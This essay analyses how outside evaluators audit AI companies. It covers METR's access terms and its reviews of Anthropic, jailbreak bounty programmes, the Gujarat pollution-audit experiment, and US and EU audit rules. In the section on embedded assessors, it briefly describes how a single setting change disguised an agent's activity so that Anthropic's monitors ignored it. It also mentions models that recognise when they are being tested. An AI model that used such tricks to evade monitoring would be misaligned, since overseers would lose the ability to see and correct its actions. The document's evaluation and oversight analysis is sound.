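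The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Some supporting details were removed without readers being told. METR says it had "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions because it wanted to keep good relationships.

METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful writers leave out weak claims anyway, so the omissions would create a bias only if METR was more willing to print weak claims that flattered a company. Its account doesn't show whether it was.

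METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. The companies may have shared different amounts of information, which would make a ranking misleading. But buyers and regulators often need comparisons, and coming last gives a company a strong reason to improve. A company that expected to come last would also have had a strong reason to leave early, so the right to leave silently could discourage comparisons even if no company threatened to use it.

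METR's confidentiality rules, as it described them in February 2026, require staff to base comments about developers only on public information. Staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules also prevent some of the best-informed people outside a company from correcting misleading public statements about it when that would require private knowledge.

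Most of what outsiders know about these compromises comes from METR itself. METR could have published the same findings without explaining what it had left out, so its candour is a reason to trust the report more than one that doesn't describe its terms of access.

### Conclusions that rest on hidden evidence

An evaluator that depends on access can still be harsh. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

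Anthropic could have blocked this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated serious criticism in this case, but weaker evidence about the veto in general, because the public may never learn about blocked reviews.

Some of the reviewers' criticism depends on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and couldn't check the examples even after reading the review.

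METR faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

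In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

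Readers know what METR concluded and roughly how much of its evidence was redacted. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most needed in such cases. A second evaluator with the same access could provide one without making any secrets public.

Evaluators can also help readers judge what a company removed or changed. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the unredacted report from Anthropic and assessed five passages missing from the public version. After reviewing a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) recommended its original review but also published an updated one, so readers can see what changed.

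Companies could also remove less from their reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a critique of an Anthropic risk report by the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic had cut an entire incident from the report. According to the critique, that incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned, and the company could have published an abstract version. Claude is not an outside tester, but the suggestion is practical because a description without names or technical details can still show what kind of safeguard failed.

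### Early copies, embargoes and exclusion

Journalists who review a product before release depend on the company to lend it to them. The loan usually comes with an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The embargo lets every reviewer publish at the same hour, so none of them gains by rushing. But a reviewer who loses early access has to buy the product on release day and publish after competitors have attracted most of the readers.

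In December 2020 the chip company Nvidia told Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that tests computer parts, that it would stop sending the channel Nvidia's own-brand graphics cards. Nvidia objected that the channel paid too little attention to ray tracing, a method of rendering light that Nvidia's cards handled better than its main rival's. Other reviewers protested, and Nvidia apologised and reversed the decision within days. The dispute was about which tests to emphasise. The channel hadn't reported any false results, and a reviewer could have satisfied Nvidia while still publishing only accurate numbers.

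A company can also use access to punish reporting by someone else at the same outlet. In 2017 Disney barred Los Angeles Times critics from advance screenings after the newspaper investigated its business dealings with the city of Anaheim. Several critics' associations responded by excluding Disney's films from their awards, and Disney lifted the ban. Stephen Totilo, editor of the games site Kotaku, wrote in *A Price of Games Journalism* (2015) that the publishers Bethesda and Ubisoft had cut off contact for long periods after the site reported on unreleased games. Kotaku kept covering their games without early copies.

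These cases became public because the outlets or their colleagues complained. A reviewer who softens a verdict to stay on the list leaves no public record, so the known cases can't show how common the pressure is.

Early access can mislead readers even when reviewers are honest and nobody punishes critics. Before the game Cyberpunk 2077 came out in December 2020, its developer, CD Projekt, gave reviewers the PC version and barred them from showing their own recordings until release. Many early reviews were enthusiastic, but they were based on the PC version. The versions for older consoles were so faulty that Sony withdrew the game from its online store about a week after release.

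AI companies use similar arrangements. In 2025 OpenAI invited the programmer Simon Willison and others to try GPT-5 before its release. Willison told his readers that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a release allowing OpenAI to film him. Once a chatbot is public, though, anyone with an account can test it within hours. A journalist denied early access is therefore delayed by a few days, but an evaluator that studies unreleased models or internal safeguards may have no way to do its work without the company's permission.

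### Terms of service and safe harbours

Even a tester who uses only a public account has to accept the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its protective measures, which is what a test of those measures involves. Software companies have also used contracts to control publication. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering tests of Oracle's database in the early 1980s, Oracle added a clause to its licence that banned customers from publishing such results without permission. Other database companies copied it, and people in the industry still call it a "DeWitt clause".

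A company can stop a tester by closing their account, which can be quicker than enforcing a contract. The artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney suspended his account and then the new ones he opened, as he and Gary Marcus reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). Southen still published his results, but a researcher who needed a stable account for months of testing might have had to give up.

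*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour for good-faith testers with two parts, legal protection against lawsuits and technical protection against account suspension. The technical protection probably matters more to most testers, because a company can easily close an account.

Developers can fairly object that if they protect testers, someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be doing research, and that person's first questions might look the same as a real tester's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers, and that suspended researchers should be able to appeal. Independent vetting would be safer than accepting everyone's word, and it would stop developers from protecting only the testers they like.

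The best-known programmes that developers have since introduced are narrower. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5's safeguards on a set of biology questions. Both programmes permitted tests that the companies' ordinary terms would forbid, but each company chose its testers. OpenAI also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that restricted what they could publish.

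A developer can also include a safe harbour in its contract with an evaluator. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also recommend preserving whistleblowing rights, so that a confidentiality clause couldn't stop evaluators from making legally protected disclosures. These promises don't protect uninvited researchers who use public accounts.

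### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team had started work. Anthropic has given the team's six members equipment and space in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require them to redact some sensitive ones.

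In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, and the monitors then ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. An evaluator who only questioned the model, or read a document describing the monitors, would probably have missed it.

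The investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research showed that investigators can be on site and still lack the access they need. They planned to stay two days but needed six. Even then, they couldn't question the model involved in the break-in or directly examine data from the relevant systems. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

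Preparing material for an outsider can reveal problems before the outsider reads it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

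Charnock and colleagues propose detailed terms for such arrangements. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refused a request, it would have to give a specific reason. The access would be continuous, because a company's systems can change soon after a review ends.

A company could gain more control over evaluators' notes by requiring evaluators to work on its laptops, restricting copies that leave the building, and having its lawyers review the notes or a third party hold them. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes would damage the evaluators' independence. A third party seems the better choice, since an evaluator who knows the company's lawyers will read every note may hesitate to write down an early suspicion.

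The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could correct errors and ask for narrow redactions, but the evaluators would control the text and tell readers whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board or another oversight body.

Amodei's own proposal has similar limits. It lets a company remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal, including details of how much AI speeds up a company's research, which would interest competitors but are also important evidence about risk. Anthropic's redactions in November show that a company can follow a rule like this and still remove most of the best evidence.

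### Closeness and security

Sharing an office with a developer's staff could deepen the social ties that some evaluators already have with them. METR had such ties before it moved into Anthropic's offices. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, and adds that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

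The point about revocation is hard to dispute. The claim that METR is too close to be useful fits the evidence less well, because METR found holes in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week visit and published a severe review after reading a report. But neither shows how evaluators will behave after a year of working alongside the people they assess.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company check their findings. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins the developer, and they would extend it to the developer's competitors. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant and rotates them. Rotation would be harder in AI, where few people can do the work and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. Checks by outside colleagues would be easier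 to arrange, but those colleagues would need to see enough of the evidence to disagree.

Developers also have good security reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A hacker who stole a remote tester's password could misuse a model without safety filters. Some of these risks are smaller when evaluators work in the developer's offices on its computers, so embedding evaluators can provide both deeper access and better security.

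An AI company may worry that an evaluator's notes will end up in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. The worry is understandable, but it gives a company the most reason to refuse access when something has gone wrong.

Security also makes findings harder to repeat. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that exact replication may be impossible when it requires a company's secret techniques or systems the company can't safely share. An outside researcher who doubts METR's findings about Anthropic can't simply run the same test. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

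Withholding a document from an evaluator does more damage than redacting a published report. An evaluator who has seen the redacted passage can tell readers whether it matters, but nobody outside the company can judge the importance of a document it withheld. Evaluators could therefore publish a list of the requests a company refused, with the company's reasons, even if they had to describe the material in general terms. The list could also record when a company ended their access, so that it couldn't do so quietly after a bad report.

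## Evidence on changing who chooses and pays the tester

A developer usually decides which outsiders may test its unreleased models, and it often pays them too. A regulator could take both decisions away from the developer. The best evidence on what would happen comes from other industries, especially from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

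In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. The factories hired and paid the auditors, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

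Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The control group of 240 plants carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
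- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

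Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some control plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without standing out.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
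|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges put in that range | 19% | 14% |

The first row counts readings rather than plants because each plant had to meet limits for several pollutants. In the control group, about 56% of readings met the limit, but auditors reported that about 85% did. The new system cut this gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

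Better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't chosen its auditor. Missing reports are a bigger concern, because about 30% of plants filed none in a given year and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that failed to report, the fall in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

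Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

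The cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters, many of which still exceeded the limits, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. These plants risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of the regulator's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

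More inspections alone achieved less. In a parallel experiment, retired officials roughly doubled the number of government inspections, from two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution in a preliminary analysis for 3ie, which helped fund the research. They suggest this was because the extra visits were still several steps away from any punishment.

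### Why no single change can take the credit

The researchers introduced the first three changes together because the sample was too small to test each separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If a regulator only raises the fee, an auditor can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still skip the measurements. Repeat measurements do little if plants can keep hiring auditors with a reputation for leniency. Assigning auditors at random prevents plants from choosing their own, but an assigned auditor can still accept a bribe, and can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

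The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump in the control group. The bonus probably helped, but it wasn't randomised separately, and something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one control plant also became more accurate at other control plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

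Gujarat kept only part of the reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in 2012, but they needed the agreement of the court that had created the system, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors, so neither companies nor officials can choose them. As of 2019, however, the regulator had not introduced the repeat measurements, which had helped make the experiment work. Its officials read the auditors' reports instead, and a report with invented numbers can look normal. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a later measurement of how truthful auditors have been under the version Gujarat adopted.

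Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on schemes similar to Gujarat's and then left their rules unchanged. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 bar auditors from having financial or professional ties to the projects they audit. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules also provide for random assignment of auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that industries may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

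### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its main rival, Moody's, had made the same change four years earlier.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings before S&P did. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied the effect of S&P's later switch by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

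S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

The study covers only S&P's switch in 1974, and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that issuers share more private information with an agency they pay. He found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and sooner, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. His explanation implies that S&P's ratings were too harsh before 1974 because it had too little information. S&P's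 ratings rose mostly for certain bonds, which fits commercial pressure better but doesn't rule out his explanation, since private information may also matter most for weaker borrowers.

Evidence from India helps separate the two explanations. Rating agencies there also sell other services to some of the companies they rate. Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that an agency rated these customers higher than did agencies that had sold them only ratings. An earlier version by Becker and Baghai puts the difference at 0.3 notches, a notch being the smallest step on the rating scale. Among companies with the same rating, the customers defaulted more often, which would not be expected if the agencies had rated them higher only because they knew more about them. The differences in ratings and defaults both grew with the amount the customers paid.

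Side business may therefore be a more serious problem than the rating fee. Scale AI is in a similar position, because it sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. A regulator that assigned AI testers at random would also have to restrict side business, or a developer could reward a lenient tester with a separate contract.

Changing who pays doesn't make a tester more skilled. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) compared three rating agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings, but argues that stopping them wouldn't by itself make ratings more accurate.

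### Rotating and appointing company auditors

A milder remedy is to let the client keep choosing its auditor but regularly change the people who do the audit. American rules require the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the regulator's data to study these changes between 2008 and 2014. Their sample covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh perspective.

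The result may reflect this form of rotation more than long relationships in general, because the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. In Gujarat, too, the control plants had to change audit firms after three years, and false reports were still common. Rotation doesn't help much when the client can choose an equally lenient replacement.

South Korea went further with a scheme introduced in 2019, under which a listed company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim associate the scheme with better financial reporting, judged mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year. A Korean-language study of 2020 to 2022, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed an auditor, and rose only at companies that had kept their previous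 auditor for about six years or more. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement under an older Korean scheme in which the regulator appointed auditors only for certain companies.

The Korean reform changed who chose the auditor, but the company still paid, and the appointed firm could ask for a high fee because the client couldn't hire another. Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* reports that listed companies' average audit fee more than doubled from its 2017 level of 125 million won, although the same law set standard audit hours, which also raised costs. Gujarat's flat fee prevented auditors from using their position to charge more.

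The Korean results may also disagree because researchers can't measure an audit's accuracy as directly as the colleges measured pollution. They have to infer it from signs such as unusually smooth profits, and different signs can lead to different conclusions.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. For some AI tests, a second tester can check a result just as directly by putting the same questions to the same version of the model and marking the answers with the same key. But a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed limit for the risk and no instrument to measure it. For such claims, an accuracy bonus would reward testers for agreeing with whoever checked them, even if both were wrong.

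Chance can also make honest testers disagree. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 10% of attempts and two testers make 100 attempts each. Their failure counts will differ by five or more over a quarter of the time. Auditors in Gujarat filed more than 13,000 readings in two years, enough for luck to average out, but an AI tester who completes a few assessments a year could win or lose a bonus by luck alone.

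A regulator could partly make up for the missing standard by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution already varies partly at random. Planting faults could be practical in AI. A developer or university could train a model to misbehave in a known way, and the regulator could give it to a tester as if it were an ordinary product. This would measure how well testers find that kind of fault, though they might still miss faults nobody had thought to plant.

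The shortage of testers is harder to solve. Gujarat's scheme had more willing auditors than it needed, and 42 audit firms worked in the sample in the first year. Advanced AI has only a few specialised private evaluators, and they don't all do the same work. SecureBio, for example, concentrates on biological risks. If only one organisation can do a particular test, a random draw will always pick it.

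Finding people to check the testers would be just as hard. The colleges that repeated the measurements in Gujarat belonged to a separate class of auditor and never competed to audit these plants. In AI, an organisation that checks another's report this year might have its own report checked by that organisation next year, which gives both a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues warn that even their checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer. University laboratories could serve as additional checkers by repeating tests on released products, but they would need the developer's permission to repeat tests on unreleased ones.

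A randomly assigned tester may also be honest but lack the necessary skill. In the earlier worked example, a pass from a skilled, honest tester raised the chance that a product was sound from 50% to 82%. A pass from an honest but less skilled tester, who passes half of the faulty products instead of a fifth, raises it to only 64%. With a skilled but biased tester, the chance is 70% if the tester reports a quarter of failures as passes, and 61% if the tester does so for half of them. Random assignment improves results only if the loss of skill is small compared with the bias it removes. The regulator could limit that loss by selecting only from testers who have shown they can do the particular test.

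Testers also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in such cases. The American study of audit partners is mildly reassuring about longer assignments, since it found no decline in quality over a partner's term, but a regulator inspected those partners' work.

A plant in Gujarat couldn't refuse its assigned auditor, whose report went to a regulator with real powers. An AI developer can refuse a tester it dislikes unless a law forbids it. It could also admit the tester but share as little as possible. If Bonsall is right that paying clients volunteer more information, an assigned tester would need a legal right to documents and systems that a hired one might get by asking. Rules on fees alone, such as Apollo's refusal of payments that depend on the result, don't provide that right.

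These conditions are easiest to meet for repeatable tests of products already on sale. Many universities and companies can run such tests, and a regulator can order a second run through an ordinary account without telling the developer, who might behave differently if it knew a test was coming. Plants in Gujarat knew the date of each audit visit and could have switched on their filters just for that day. Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them.

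A trial in AI wouldn't have to be large. If testers chosen by developers wrongly passed 29% of models with planted faults, and assigned testers wrongly passed 5%, about 40 tests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reform worked only half as well, the trial would need about 190 tests in each group. Developers already cite hundreds of evaluations in their system cards, so persuading them to accept testers they didn't choose would be harder than running enough tests.

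## Proposed and enacted rules for outside audits of AI companies

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Connecticut is preparing a voluntary trial, a stricter bill is before Congress, and the EU has a code of practice on outside evaluation. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. All five schemes let the company choose its own auditor, but they differ in what the auditor may see and what happens after an unfavourable report.

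Connecticut's trial and the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI companies against set standards. The column for the federal bill shows its rules for the largest developers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
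| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with the pilot from July 2027 | Bill in a House committee | Applies to companies that sign it | Voluntary promise |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Company, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer | Normally the company | Developer | Normally the developer | Developer |
| Who licenses it? | Nobody | State consumer protection department | Commerce Department | Nobody | Nobody |
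| What may it see? | All materials it reasonably needs | Depends on the company's willingness to take part | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The model and the information needed to test it | Depends on the contract |
| Who reads the report? | Public and state officials, with redactions | State-appointed reviewers study the pilot as a whole | Commerce Department, and the public with redactions | European AI Office | The company and a committee of its board |
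| What if it finds fault? | Fines if the developer broke the Act | Probably no certificate | Written response, and an emergency order if disaster is imminent | The AI Office can step in | The company decides |

### The state laws

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

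The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but a separate consulting contract might not. Such a contract could still bias an audit, since Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, which include keeping to its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Act lists the subjects a framework has to cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply more easily by promising less. Still, an annual audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its published promises.

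Developers must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act, but they can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on their premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety, and state officials also receive the redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

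Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which began as Senate Bill 5, includes a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to verify that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the legislature's analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, says the pilot will start on 1 July 2027. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, describes the pilot as voluntary and places it in a different bill, HB 5222.

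According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal think tank LawAI, certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. A company that expects to fail can choose not to take part, so the pilot may show how verifiers work with willing, well-prepared companies but will be a poor guide to how they would handle a reluctant one.

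Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them. Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 passed. LawAI reports that the bill, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed in the latest session. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list it as passed in September and describe a law that lets organisations apply for IVO status but doesn't require any developer to use an IVO.

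### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a company to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department if, over three years, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need only an annual audit much like the one in Illinois.

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. The bill treats precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to judgement, so a verifier who wanted to please a developer could take an optimistic view of the benefits.

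At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, giving the developer less chance to get a finished report softened before officials saw it. The report would also have to describe any important limits on what the IVO could examine, so a developer couldn't quietly withhold documents. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so in a further report. The developer would publish a redacted copy of each regular report, and federal or state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought too broad.

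To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose the licence if its independence weakened, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. The last ground would not apply if the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give verifiers good reason to document the problems they find.

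The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the injured person would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would pay no damages, so its main incentive to be careful would have to be the risk of losing its licence.

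LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committees on 23 July 2026 and lists it as pending. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so the bill's prospects look poor. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

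Even if the bill became law, the largest developers would have up to a year to comply after the Commerce Department first licensed an IVO able to take on a client, so slow licensing would delay the assessments. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. That could replace Illinois's audits with federal ones, which would be stricter for the largest companies.

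### The EU Code and the White House Accord

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that companies that sign ensure "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code allows exceptions, including when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Few organisations specialise in these tests, so a company might qualify for that exception without trying to avoid scrutiny.

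Companies that sign the Code report their safety work to the European AI Office. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses must still satisfy the AI Act another way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's evaluators mainly test models, while the auditors in Illinois will examine how a company behaves.

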